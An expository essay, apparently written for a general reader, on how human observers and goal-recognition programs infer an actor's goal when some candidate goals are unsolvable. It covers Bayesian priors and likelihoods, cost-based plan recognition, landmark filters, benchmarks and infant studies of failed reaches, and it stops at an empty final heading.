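# How people infer an actor's goal when some candidate goals cannot be achieved

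## How an observer infers a goal, and what makes a goal unsolvable

Goal recognition means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Psychologists study how people do this, and computer scientists write programs that do it. Both fields describe an actor, who may be a person, an animated figure or a program, and an observer, who watches the actor and has a list of candidate goals that might explain the behaviour. In most research, the actor could achieve every goal on the list. Observers in ordinary life cannot assume this, because people try doors that turn out to be locked and walk to shops that have closed.

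Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) give a simple example in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*. A security guard watching a camera feed sees a person approach a locked door. The door leads to a conference room, and there is a lounge outside it. If the person walks past without stopping, the guard will probably think they were going to the lounge. If they stand at the door for a long time, the guard may conclude that they wanted to enter the conference room, which they currently cannot do. This seems sensible, because someone who expected the door to open, or who is wondering where to find a key, has a reason to stop there, while someone going to the lounge does not.

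Before the person came near the door, the guard had some reason to favour the lounge, since people seldom set out for a room they cannot get into. The pause, however, is a reason to favour the conference room.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, keeps the two considerations apart. For goals it reads:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × P(behaviour | goal)

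P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gives a goal before seeing the actor do anything. P(behaviour | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if the actor had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the behaviour. "Behaviour" can include more than movement. Zhang and colleagues record each action together with the time the actor spent thinking before it, so a pause can serve as evidence.

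Suppose an observer is considering two possible goals for an actor. The actor can reach goal A, but goal B is unsolvable, meaning that no sequence of available actions leads to it, so the observer considers B somewhat less likely. The actor then takes a step that someone pursuing A would take 20% of the time and someone pursuing B would take 80% of the time.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the step | Product | Posterior |
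|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (solvable) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| B (unsolvable) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

After a single step, the impossible goal, B, is the most probable. If B had been solvable and had started at 0.5, equal with A, the same step would have raised its probability to 0.80. The discount for being unsolvable therefore still lowers B's probability, but the evidence from the step outweighs it.

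The arithmetic is easier to follow in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two goals' probabilities, because the prior and the evidence add on that scale. In natural logarithms, B starts 0.41 below A, the step adds 1.39, and B ends 0.98 above A, which gives B the same probability as before, 0.73. Each further step adds its own term.

Suppose the observer reasons that nobody can carry out a plan for B, so no behaviour can be part of one, and B's likelihood must be zero. B's product is then 0.4 × 0, and A's posterior probability is 1, even though an actor pursuing A would rarely take that step. Later steps cannot change this, because the likelihood of a series of steps is the product of one factor for each step, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Even if the actor spent an hour trying to open B's door, the observer would remain certain of A. A prior of zero for B has the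 same effect.

A goal can recover from a very small likelihood, but not from a likelihood of zero. If the first step had a probability of 0.01 under B, the probability of B would fall to about 0.03, and three more steps with the original odds of 0.8 to 0.2 would raise it to 0.68. Programs built on classical planners, which search for a complete route to a stated goal, can't bring back an unsolvable goal in this way because they filter it out at the start. The guard at the camera evidently can reconsider such a goal.

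### Inverse planning

The figures 0.2 and 0.8 were made up for the example, but a real observer has to get such figures from some idea of how people with a given goal behave. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers get them from an idea of how people plan. They compare this to vision, which researchers often describe as inverse graphics. Graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision works back from the image to the scene. Similarly, planning turns a goal into actions, and an observer works back from the actions to the goal.

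In their model, the actor moves through a maze and incurs a small penalty for every move until it reaches its goal, so a rational actor takes a short route. The modeled actor, called a Boltzmann agent, picks better moves more often than worse ones, and a parameter, β, sets how reliably it does so. The likelihood of a path, given a goal, is the probability that a Boltzmann agent with that goal would take it.

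One pair of mazes shows what this adds to noting which way the actor is heading. In both, an animated figure went around a wall with goals A and B on the far side. When the wall was solid, the path suited both goals about equally well, and participants rated them about equally likely while the figure was still going around. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, a figure heading for B would have gone through it, and participants who saw the same path rated B less likely.

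The model fitted people's judgements closely. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated 99 animations of this sort, and the best version of the model, which allowed the figure's goal to change along the way, correlated with their average ratings at 0.97. This slightly overstates the support for the theory, because a crude rule that uses only the latest move reached 0.96. The two make the same predictions on most paths. Their performance differed much more in the third experiment, where participants watched a figure make several trips and then predicted its route from a new starting point. A planning model that allowed for intermediate goals correlated with their answers at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extension of the crude rule. For mazes, at least, there is good evidence that people reason from something like a planner. Researchers are still extending the method, most recently to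 social ties in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026).

The experiments provide less evidence about impossible goals, because the figure could reach every goal marked in the mazes. Baker and colleagues describe the prior as covering goals that are "realizable in the environment", which excludes unsolvable ones. They also assume that the actor sees the whole maze, so its beliefs about the maze are complete and correct.

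*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot infer what an actor wants from behaviour alone, without assuming anything about how the actor plans. It describes an actor as a pair: a reward function (what the actor wants) and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Someone who walks past the conference room may therefore want to get in, if the observer supposes a planner that ignores what the actor wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help either, since the explanation that the actor wants the exact opposite and plans exactly backwards is about as simple as the sensible one. The observer has to add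 an assumption that no amount of watching could supply. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share such assumptions.

The usual assumption that actors take roughly efficient routes gives no guidance for an unsolvable goal, because no route leads to it. The observer also needs an assumption about what people do when a goal is impossible. They might never set out, or they might set out because they have not looked far enough ahead to see the problem. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled actors with this kind of short-sightedness in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Each actor searches a limited number of possible states, carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again. An online planner like this can take several steps towards B before the search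 runs out of options, so a likelihood of 0.8 under an impossible goal makes sense. An offline planner, which works out the complete route before moving, would find no route to B and so would not move.

### Three ways for a goal to be out of reach

Computer scientists who work on planning define solvability exactly. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026), for example, defines a planning task as a set of facts that may be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state, and a goal, which is a set of facts that must all hold at the end. The task is unsolvable if no sequence of actions leads from the initial state to a state where all the goal facts hold. Solvability therefore depends on which actions are on the list. Someone who can only walk and push at doors cannot get into the locked conference room, but the goal becomes solvable if "ask the guard to unlock it" is added to the list. An observer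 and an actor with different actions in mind could disagree about whether the goal is impossible even if neither is wrong about the lock.

The conference room is unsolvable from the start. In other cases, the goal was reachable until the actor made it unreachable. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) gives the example of a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto target squares. The worker cannot pull boxes, so the box can never leave the corner. Such a state is called a dead end, which *A Planning Compilation to Reason about Goal Achievement at Planning Time* (2025) defines as a non-goal state from which no goal state is reachable. That definition also covers the opening position of any unsolvable puzzle, as *The FF Planning System* (2011) notes. For an observer, it is more useful to keep the term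 for states that the actor has entered by its own move, because the actor's earlier behaviour may have made sense for the goal. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people a figure that uses a key on the first door on the way to a red gem, without collecting two more keys, and gets stuck at a second door.

A goal can also be unachievable because its object is missing. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who walks past a Korean food truck, goes round a building, sees a Lebanese truck parked there, and turns back to the Korean one. Participants judged that the student most wanted Mexican food, although the Mexican truck had not come to campus that day. The walk was reasonable for somebody who thought the Mexican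 truck might be there, so the student had made no planning mistake.

In all of these cases the actor fails to get what they want, and it is easy to lump them together. The mathematics does not allow it. A common way to compute the likelihood, in the form that *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives it, is:

P(a | b, g) = exp(−β Q(b, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(b, a′))

Here g is the goal, b is the state the actor believes the world to be in, and Q(b, a) is the estimated cost of the best plan for g that begins with action a. The sum runs over all the actions available to the actor, and a larger β means the actor chooses low-cost plans more reliably. If the estimates are accurate, a goal the actor cannot reach has an infinite cost, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero.

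The student believes the Mexican truck is a short walk away, so the cost of reaching it is finite under that belief and the formula gives ordinary probabilities. Walking round the building then correctly counts as evidence that the student wants Mexican food. With the red gem, spending the key at once has an infinite cost, while fetching the other keys has a finite one. The formula therefore gives the figure's actual move a probability of exactly zero if it wanted the red gem, so an honest mistake becomes conclusive proof that it wanted something else. For the conference room, if the person knows that the door is locked and there is no other way in, every action has an infinite cost and the formula comes to zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The modeller has to add a rule by hand, such as dropping the goal, capping the cost at some large number, or using a planner that looks less far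 ahead.

The b in the formula also separates what is impossible from what the actor believes is impossible, a distinction the locked-door example tends to blur. Only the actor's belief can guide what the actor does. People work hard at impossible tasks without knowing they are impossible, and they give up on tasks they could have done. The guard knows that the door is locked, but the person in front of it may not, and the pause may be the moment they find out. Impossibility can also be hard to recognise. According to *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, identifying dead ends is NP-complete in many environments, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The actor and the observer may both be unaware that a hard puzzle has no solution.

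Philosophers disagree about whether someone can intend to do what they believe they cannot. Aristotle held, in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that a person can wish for the impossible, such as immortality, but would seem silly to claim to have chosen it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that observers probably expect people to pursue goals they can reach, since people are often right about what is possible and seldom bother with a goal they think is out of reach.

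That argument supports discounting an unsolvable goal before the actor moves, but it leaves open how the observer interprets the moves. Solvability might change the prior, the likelihood, both or neither. If it changes only the prior, B starts at 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the step towards it counts for as much as it would if B were solvable. If it changes only the likelihood, B starts with the same probability as A, but the step counts for more or less. If it changes neither, the observer gives A and B the same starting probability and interprets the step in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues assign solvability to the prior because it is a property of the goal, not of the actor's actions, though an actor's behaviour plainly can depend on whether a plan exists. A lower prior reduces B's log odds by the same amount whatever the actor does, while the effect of a changed likelihood varies from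 one action to the next. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs judgements of the same goals before and after the actor moves.

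## Recognition programs that rule out impossible goals

Many goal-recognition programs account for solvability through the likelihood. If no plan for a goal fits what the actor did, the program assigns the behaviour zero probability under that goal, which rules the goal out.

Most of these programs build on the work of Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner. Earlier researchers had mostly written libraries of plans by hand and matched an actor's behaviour against them, so a program could recognise only the plans in its library. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, which works out plans from a description of the available actions. The method also needs the starting state, a list of candidate goals, and a sequence of observed actions, which may have gaps.

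### Keeping the goals that have a fitting plan

A plan fits the observations if it contains the observed actions in the same order, with any number of other actions in between. The 2009 program keeps a goal if at least one optimal (lowest-cost) plan for it fits. In one example, an actor starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees a move from A to B and later a move from F to G. Some optimal routes to I and to K include both moves, but no optimal route to C does, so the program discards C.

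Listing every optimal plan would take too long, so Ramírez and Geffner compare plan costs instead. They give each observed action a marker that switches on only when the actor performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. The planner then finds the lowest cost of reaching the goal, with and without the requirement that every marker be on. If the two costs are equal, the observed actions are part of an optimal plan. In an example with lettered blocks, the actor may be building a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray", each of which takes 14 actions. Plans that include the observed actions take more than 14 actions for "year" and "yeast" but still 14 for "tray", so only "tray" remains.

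An unsolvable goal has no plans, so it has no optimal plan, and the definition excludes it. A program that applies the cost test literally, however, accepts the goal, because its cost is infinite both with and without the markers, and the test treats the two costs as equal. This discrepancy did not matter in the navigation tests, because Ramírez and Geffner built maps on which the actor could get from any location to any other.

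### From a filter to a likelihood

A more obvious weakness of the 2009 method is that one wasted step can eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, shows this on an 11-by-11 grid. The actor starts in the middle of the bottom row and wanders to one of six possible goals. Its path is not part of a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 program would reject all six, including the one the actor reaches.

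The 2010 method replaces the yes-or-no test with a likelihood based on a difference in cost:

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β Δ(G, O))

Here c(G, O) is the lowest cost of any plan for goal G that includes the observed actions O, and c(G, not O) is the lowest cost of any plan for G that does not include them. A larger β again means a more reliable actor. Since P(O | G) and P(not O | G) add up to one, the likelihood of the observed actions is 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). Both costs can be found by running an ordinary planner twice for each goal.

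Suppose an actor can move one square at a time, up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per move. The observer sees it take one step up and is considering three goals, all equally likely beforehand. With β set to 1, the calculation goes as follows:

| Candidate goal | Cost with the step up | Cost without it | Difference | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, three squares straight up | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
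| L, three squares up and two left | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| D, two squares straight down | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The step up lies on a shortest route to both M and L, so the 2009 program would keep both goals but could not rank them. The 2010 method gives M a higher probability than L, because somebody heading for M can avoid that first step only by making a detour, while somebody heading for L could just as well have started by going left. The 2009 program would discard goal D, but the 2010 method gives it a probability of 0.08 because people sometimes set off in the wrong direction.

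### What happens when a cost is infinite

Now suppose that the actor's starting row has one-way gates along its upper edge, so nobody who goes up can come back down. The costs for M and L stay the same. For D, the cost without the step is still 2, but the cost with the step is infinite because the actor can no longer reach D. The difference Δ is therefore infinite, so exp(−βΔ) and the likelihood are both zero. The probability of D falls from 0.08 to exactly 0, and the probabilities of M and L rise to 0.64 and 0.36. As with the red gem, if the actor wants D and goes up by mistake, the program rules out the true goal.

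Ramírez and Geffner discuss the opposite case, in which every plan for a goal includes the observed actions. The cost of avoiding those actions is then infinite, so the difference is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1.

A goal that was unsolvable from the start is harder to handle. Suppose the gates are gone and there is a fourth candidate, X, a square with walls on all sides. The actor cannot reach X whether or not it takes the step up, so both costs are infinite. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the programmer has to choose a convention for the difference.

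Setting the likelihood to zero rules out X. The programmer could instead assume that the step didn't change the cost of X and set the difference to zero, which gives a likelihood of 0.5. X would then have a posterior of 0.25, the same as L and about four times that of D. Its likelihood would also stay at 0.5 whatever the actor did next, even if the actor hammered on the walls of X or left the grid. Capping every infinite cost at some large number, such as 1,000, would give X the same likelihood, since 1,000 minus 1,000 is also zero. With the gates in place, the cap would still leave D with practically no chance, because its difference would be 998. A program with a cap would therefore assign a much higher likelihood to a goal that was never reachable than to one that had just become unreachable.

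Ramírez and Geffner explicitly assume that the actor achieves the goal, though perhaps inefficiently, and this assumption also rules out any goal that a dead end has made impossible. They calculate the likelihood by adding up the probabilities of all the action sequences that contain the observed actions, and they give a probability of zero to every sequence that does not achieve the goal. An unsolvable goal therefore has a likelihood of zero. The parameter β controls only how much inefficiency to expect, so no positive value of β can raise that likelihood above zero.

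### Filters in the systems that followed

Pattison and Long, in *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* (2010), described the 2009 program as removing goals once they become impossible and never reconsidering them. Their own program, AUTOGRAPH, did not need a list of candidates, because it treated any combination of reachable facts as a possible goal. If an action destroyed a fact that no action could restore, the program could drop that fact from its later guesses. AUTOGRAPH could still give some probability to impossible goals, because it estimated the probability of a combination by multiplying the probabilities of the individual facts, and facts that are reachable one by one may not be reachable together. Pattison and Long accepted this because finding the unreachable combinations is as hard as planning.

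Other programs filter goals by landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. If the only way into a locked room is through its door, the door being unlocked is a landmark for getting into the room. In *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016), Pereira and Meneguzzi calculate the share of each goal's landmarks that the actor has achieved. They keep the goal with the highest share, along with any others within a chosen threshold of it.

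In their results, a strict filter reduced accuracy. In a test with 20 candidate words and a tenth of the actions visible, the program found the true goal 36% of the time with a threshold of zero and 89% of the time with a threshold of 30%. Ramírez and Geffner's method found it 84% of the time but took about 15 times as long. When Pereira and Meneguzzi put their filter in front of that method, the combination ran more than three times faster than the method alone, but accuracy fell to 53% because the method could not recover a true goal that the filter had thrown out.

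However, a landmark filter measures progress toward a goal, not whether the goal can still be achieved. If an actor achieves most of a goal's landmarks and then makes the goal unreachable, the landmark count stays high because it never goes down. The filter may therefore keep a goal that the cost formula would eliminate, and it may discard a reachable goal that the actor has not started on. It also doesn't reliably catch goals that were impossible from the start. Programs usually find landmarks with a shortcut that ignores how actions can undo earlier facts, which can make an impossible goal look achievable.

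Permanently ruling out a goal can cause serious errors even when every goal is achievable. *Knowledge Goal Recognition for Interactive Narratives* (Siler and Ware, 2023) adapted the 2009 approach to computer games in which a player may want to learn something as well as obtain something. In the test story, a bandit has stolen a coin and a sword. The player may want to get either object back, or to learn why the bandit took it. The program checks the player's actions one at a time and permanently removes a goal as soon as it reaches an action that its model of the player cannot explain.

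Siler and Ware tested it on simulated players. One version of the program assumed that players hope for the best and never take a redundant action, but it was tested on cautious players who planned for bad luck. It identified 59 true goals and missed 3,601, a success rate of 2%. When a version that assumed caution was tested on optimistic players, it identified 59 and missed 117, a success rate of 33%. None of the missed goals was impossible, because Siler and Ware took all the behaviour from playthroughs that achieved the goal. The cautious players had taken longer and safer routes than the program allowed for. The figures are upper bounds on error, since Siler and Ware deliberately paired opposite extremes, but they show how much ruling out goals depends on having the right model of the actor.

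### Goal recognition in 2026

Recent programs tolerate much more untidy behaviour, but most still require a goal to have a solution. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement most clearly. It describes a program for tasks that break down into smaller tasks, such as making soup, which includes picking up an onion and chopping it. An earlier program of this kind would reject soup as the goal if the cook also picked up a plate, because no soup recipe in its library of tasks called for one. The new method allows for irrelevant actions, so picking up the plate only makes soup a less likely goal.

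Zhang, Ip and colleagues also prove that a goal with a prior above zero has a posterior above zero if and only if some solution to the goal contains the observed actions. If soup requires an onion and the kitchen has none, soup has a probability of zero, however long the cook searches the cupboards.

The proof concerns an ideal planner that finds a solution whenever there is one. Real planners run out of time, and Zhang, Ip and colleagues point out that a time-out does not show that no plan exists. Their program therefore collects a small number of goals for which the planner can find a fitting plan, five in the experiments, and ignores the rest. One of their test domains has more than 1,000 possible combinations of dishes. In practice, the program can ignore a goal that is merely hard for the planner, just as it ignores an impossible one.

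In *Planning as Goal Recognition*, Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) explicitly set undefined probabilities to zero. They say this reflects an observer who "assumes unknown trajectories are not goal directed". This suits their purpose, which is to help a planner search by using goal recognition to identify which of several partial routes looks most like it is heading for a single goal. A planner has no use for a route that cannot reach the goal, but an observer may still want to know why somebody took it.

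Even a program that reasons about costs need not rule out an impossible goal. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, divide the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the best plan that also includes the observed actions, instead of subtracting one from the other. The likelihood is proportional to exp(ratio / τ), where τ sets how much the ratio matters. In the grid with one-way gates, the ratio is 1 for M and L. For D it is 2 divided by infinity, which is zero, and the exponential of zero is 1. With τ at 1, D gets a probability of 0.16, whereas the cost difference gave it zero. This looks like a by-product of the formula, since Persiani and Hellström assume that every goal has an optimal plan and are mainly interested in robots that make their intentions clear. For the walled-in square X, the ratio is infinity over infinity,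 which is undefined, as the cost difference was.

The standard tests give programmers little reason to worry about ruling out unsolvable goals. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that virtually all recent recognisers use one of two collections of problems. The makers of such problems pick a true goal, run a planner to find a plan for it, and show the recogniser some of the actions. The true goal therefore always has a solution, so a program never loses points for ruling out unsolvable goals. Abdelwahed and colleagues improve the tests by generating several different plans for each goal, so that a recogniser cannot rely on the kind of plan one planner tends to produce. In their opening example, a landmark-based program found the right goal from only one of five such plans. Their method still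 starts from a plan that works, so it does not test recognisers on true goals that cannot be achieved.

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same kind of test, describing planning problems and asking the models to score the candidate goals. The best was GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its accuracy rose from 67% with a tenth of the actions visible to 97% with all of them, close to the 99% of a landmark-based program. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at about 44% however many actions were visible. In every problem the actor had carried out a complete plan for the true goal, so the study does not show whether a language model would attribute an unreachable goal to someone.

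That study hid some of the actions, which accidentally made others look impossible to perform. In one such case, GPT-OSS gave every goal the same score. In another, Qwen 3.5, a small model from Alibaba, responded that the sequence was impossible and gave no answer. In both cases the actions seemed impossible, rather than the goal.

The labelling scheme in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, is closer to what the guard at the camera does. For each step, the labeller first selects the subgoals that the agent is working toward, then separately marks whether the agent could complete them. An agent can therefore count as working toward a subgoal it cannot complete, for example because a file is missing or an application has a fault. The scheme is a set of instructions for labellers, not an inference program, but it shows that researchers who need to describe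 failed attempts find it useful to separate the two judgements.

### The case for the veto

The best argument for ruling out impossible goals is that competent, well-informed actors rarely pursue them. Ramírez and Geffner assume that both the actor and the observer know the starting state completely. An actor who also plans well will then know which goals are impossible and have no reason to act on them. Engineers build some agents to behave this way. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), an agent surveys the coasts of islands after a tsunami, and it drops a goal when the current state meets that goal's condition for being unachievable. An observer who knew the agent's design and had the same information would be right to rule out that goal too.

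For people, the argument supports only giving impossible goals a low prior, if actors rarely pursue them. The prior should stay above zero so that later evidence can still overcome it. Including an impossible goal barely affects the inference when the actor wants something else, because steps towards the real goal quickly make the impossible goal's small probability smaller.

The assumption of full information is also least safe in some of the settings where recognition would be most useful. One of the test domains in the 2010 paper is intrusion detection, where the actor is a hacker who may want to break into a server, vandalise it or steal information. Real intruders often do not know which servers they can get into until they have tried. If an intruder spends a night attacking a secure server, the network's defenders would want to know what the intruder was after, but a program that had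 ruled out that server as a target could not identify that goal.

If a program doesn't rule out impossible goals, it needs another way to set their likelihoods, as defenders of the veto can fairly point out. A bad substitute may be worse than none, as with the convention that gave the walled-in square a constant likelihood of 0.5. A better one has to start from what people do when they try for something and don't get it.

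## Infants who watch an action fail

Failed attempts are useful to developmental psychologists because the outcome does not show the infant what the actor was trying to do. If an adult reaches for a ball and picks it up, an infant who later expects her to go for the ball may simply have noticed how the action ended. If she never gets the ball, the infant has to work out her goal from the attempt. In nearly all of the experiments, though, the actor fails to reach a goal that is, strictly speaking, achievable.

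### Finishing what the adult could not do

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 18-month-olds with five toys made for the experiment, so no child could have played with them before. One was a dumbbell made of two wooden cubes joined by tubes, which came apart only with a hard pull. Another was a box with a recessed button and a separate stick for pressing it. Ten children watched an adult pull the dumbbell apart, press the button with the stick, and complete a similar action with each of the other toys. Another ten watched him try each action three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down beside the button. He said nothing about failing and did not show it on his face. After each demonstration, the child had 20 seconds with the toy.

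The children who had seen only failures performed the intended action in 40 of 50 trials, compared with 38 of 50 for those who had seen it succeed. They were also nearly as quick, averaging about five seconds instead of four. To find out how often children would do these things anyway, Meltzoff gave the toys to ten more children without a demonstration. Another ten watched the adult handle the toys for the same length of time without attempting the action, for example by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Together, these two groups performed the actions in 22 of 100 trials.

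The children were not just copying what they saw, because the adult they watched had missed every time. They could have copied the misses, since nine of the ten children who instead saw the adult handle the toys aimlessly reproduced at least one of his pointless movements. The adult also missed first to the left, then to the right, then somewhere else, so a child who continued the pattern would have produced another miss.

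A second experiment tested whether the direction of movement was enough to suggest the goal. Thirty children watched a person's hand slip off the dumbbell, and another thirty watched a mechanical device whose pincers pulled and slipped along much the same path. Of the children who had watched the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. Meltzoff (2005), in *Imitation and Other Minds*, reports that children did pull the dumbbell apart after seeing the device succeed, so they were willing to learn from a device.

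The dumbbell was so tight that the children's hands sometimes slipped off it, just as the adult's had. When this happened, they immediately pulled harder. In a later experiment, Meltzoff used a dumbbell too big for an 18-month-old's hands. After watching an adult fail to pull it apart, children gripped one end between their knees and pulled the other with both hands. They had evidently adopted the adult's goal and were looking for their own way to achieve it.

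This method, which Meltzoff calls behavioural re-enactment, requires a child to produce an outcome that nobody has shown them, so success is hard to explain as a passive reaction. Failure is harder to interpret, because the child may understand the goal but lack the skill. Even among the ten children who saw an adult fit a plastic square over a peg, six did not manage it themselves. Meltzoff cautions that children who succeed may attribute an intention to the adult, or may see the action as having a goal without thinking about the adult's mind.

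### Whether the toys gave the answer away

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) proposed in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* that children might be learning about the toys instead of the adult. When the adult tried to drop a string of beads into a cylinder and missed, the beads touched the rim. In Meltzoff's control group, the beads fell to one side without touching the cylinder. A child who sees the beads touch the cylinder may think of putting them in, regardless of what the adult was trying to do.

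Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with forty children of about 19 months and added a group who never saw anyone handle the toys. These children saw each toy in its starting state, then a screen, then the finished result, such as the dumbbell in two pieces. The researchers also recorded each child's first action, reasoning that it should reflect what the child learned by watching, while later actions may reflect what the child discovered by playing.

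| What the children saw | Meltzoff, within 20 seconds | Huang and colleagues, within 20 seconds | Huang and colleagues, first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action succeeding | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| The action failing | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| Only the start and the result | not tested | 48% | 26% |
| The adult handling the toys | 20% | 25% | 12% |

The difference between 48% and 54% was not statistically significant, so children may not need to see an attempt. When Huang and colleagues counted only first actions, children who had seen failures did not do significantly better than those who had seen the toys handled. In a second experiment, the researchers showed children the relevant parts of the toys close together, without attempting or completing the action. Within 20 seconds, these children produced as many of the intended actions as those who had watched failed attempts.

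This objection is serious for the beads and the box, where the adult brings two objects together. The start-and-result group is less of a problem for Meltzoff, because those children saw the finished outcome, which the children who watched failures had to work out. Also, with only ten children in each group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups were alike.

The objection explains the dumbbell results least well. The dumbbell's parts are already joined, so a failed pull does not bring anything together. The person and the mechanical device also did nearly the same thing to it, so a child learning only about the toy should have learned about as much from either. The sixfold difference in results between the person and the device is the best evidence that toddlers respond to the attempt itself.

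### Measuring how long infants look

Re-enactment does not work with younger infants. Meltzoff found that 15-month-olds behaved much like 18-month-olds, but 9-month-olds who had watched failures did no better than infants who had seen no demonstration. Huang and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which Bellagamba and Tomasello found that 12-month-olds seldom completed the actions either.

For infants this young, researchers usually measure looking time. They repeat an event until the infant loses interest, then change something and see whether the infant looks longer. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, describe Woodward's experiment, which established this method for studying reaching. Infants watched a hand grasp one of two toys until they lost interest, and the experimenter then swapped the toys' positions. Infants looked longer when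 the hand went to the same place and grasped the other toy than when it went to a new place and grasped the same toy. If they had remembered only the direction of the reach, they should have done the opposite.

But the hand touched the toy every time, so infants might have linked the hand with whatever it touched. A failed reach removes the touch, but the infant could still be following the direction of the arm. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe another design, which separates the goal from the path. An agent repeatedly goes round an obstacle to reach a target. The experimenter then takes the obstacle away, and the agent either goes straight to the target or makes the same detour. Infants look longer at the detour, which is no longer needed, even though the straight path is the new movement. In a control condition, the obstacle had never been in the way and the agent had made the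 detour for no reason. Infants then looked about equally at both paths, so they were not just reacting to detours.

Brandone and Wellman (*You Can't Always Get What You Want*, 2009) showed successful and failed reaches to infants of 8, 10 and 12 months. The two older groups treated both kinds of reach as directed at a goal, but the 8-month-olds did so only when the reach succeeded. Since they could follow the successful reaches, their difficulty with the failed ones was probably due to the missing outcome rather than the procedure.

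Looking time is a less direct measure than re-enactment. It shows that an infant distinguishes two events, but the researcher has to infer why. Looking-time tests also require much less of infants, which may be why infants pass them months before they complete an adult's action. Meltzoff (2011) acknowledges in *Social cognition and the origins of imitation, empathy, and theory of mind* that infants may know more than they can show through their actions.

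Hamlin, Hallinan and Woodward instead had infants watch an adult strain to reach one of two toys and then choose a toy themselves. The infants were more likely to choose the toy the adult had reached for. Meltzoff and Williamson (2010) consider this task easier than re-enactment because the infant can see the object of the reach and does not have to imagine an outcome. The choice alone does not show whether the infant understood the adult's goal or just looked where the arm was pointing.

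### When a second hand blocks the first

Mascaro and Kovács (2026), in *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, used a blocked reach to study whether infants expect a person's actions to be consistent with one another. Nine-month-olds saw two gloved hands on a table, while a screen hid the person or people wearing the gloves. The white-gloved hand collected three toy blocks and put them in a row. It then reached for a fourth, but the black-gloved hand grabbed its wrist and stopped it. The screen then went up to show either one person wearing both gloves or two people wearing one each. Infants who think people do not usually block their own actions should expect two people.

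In a baseline version, Mascaro and Kovács digitally removed the fourth block. The hands moved exactly as before, but the white-gloved hand was now reaching for an empty patch of table. This controls for the direction of movement and the sight of one hand grabbing another.

The first experiment, with 16 infants in each condition, gave a mixed result. Infants in the baseline condition looked longer at two people than at one (15.0 seconds versus 11.2), probably because two people are more interesting to look at. This difference disappeared when there was a fourth block. The second experiment avoided this problem by always revealing one person. Its 32 infants looked at that person for an average of 14.6 seconds after a blocked reach for a block, and 9.7 seconds after a blocked reach for nothing. The extra block does not explain the difference, because infants had looked equally long at the two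 scenes before the hands moved. However, the effect appeared only in infants who saw the version with the block first.

The design relies on nine-month-olds being able to identify the goal of a blocked reach. Brandone and Wellman found this ability at ten months but not at eight, so infants of nine months may not have it. Mascaro and Kovács made the task easier, though, by first showing the hand collecting three identical blocks. Infants could infer from those successes that the goal was to collect blocks and apply that to the fourth, without having to work out the goal from the failed reach. The experiment is therefore better evidence that infants continue to attribute a goal when something blocks it than that they can infer a goal from failure alone.

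### Unwilling, unable and unsuccessful

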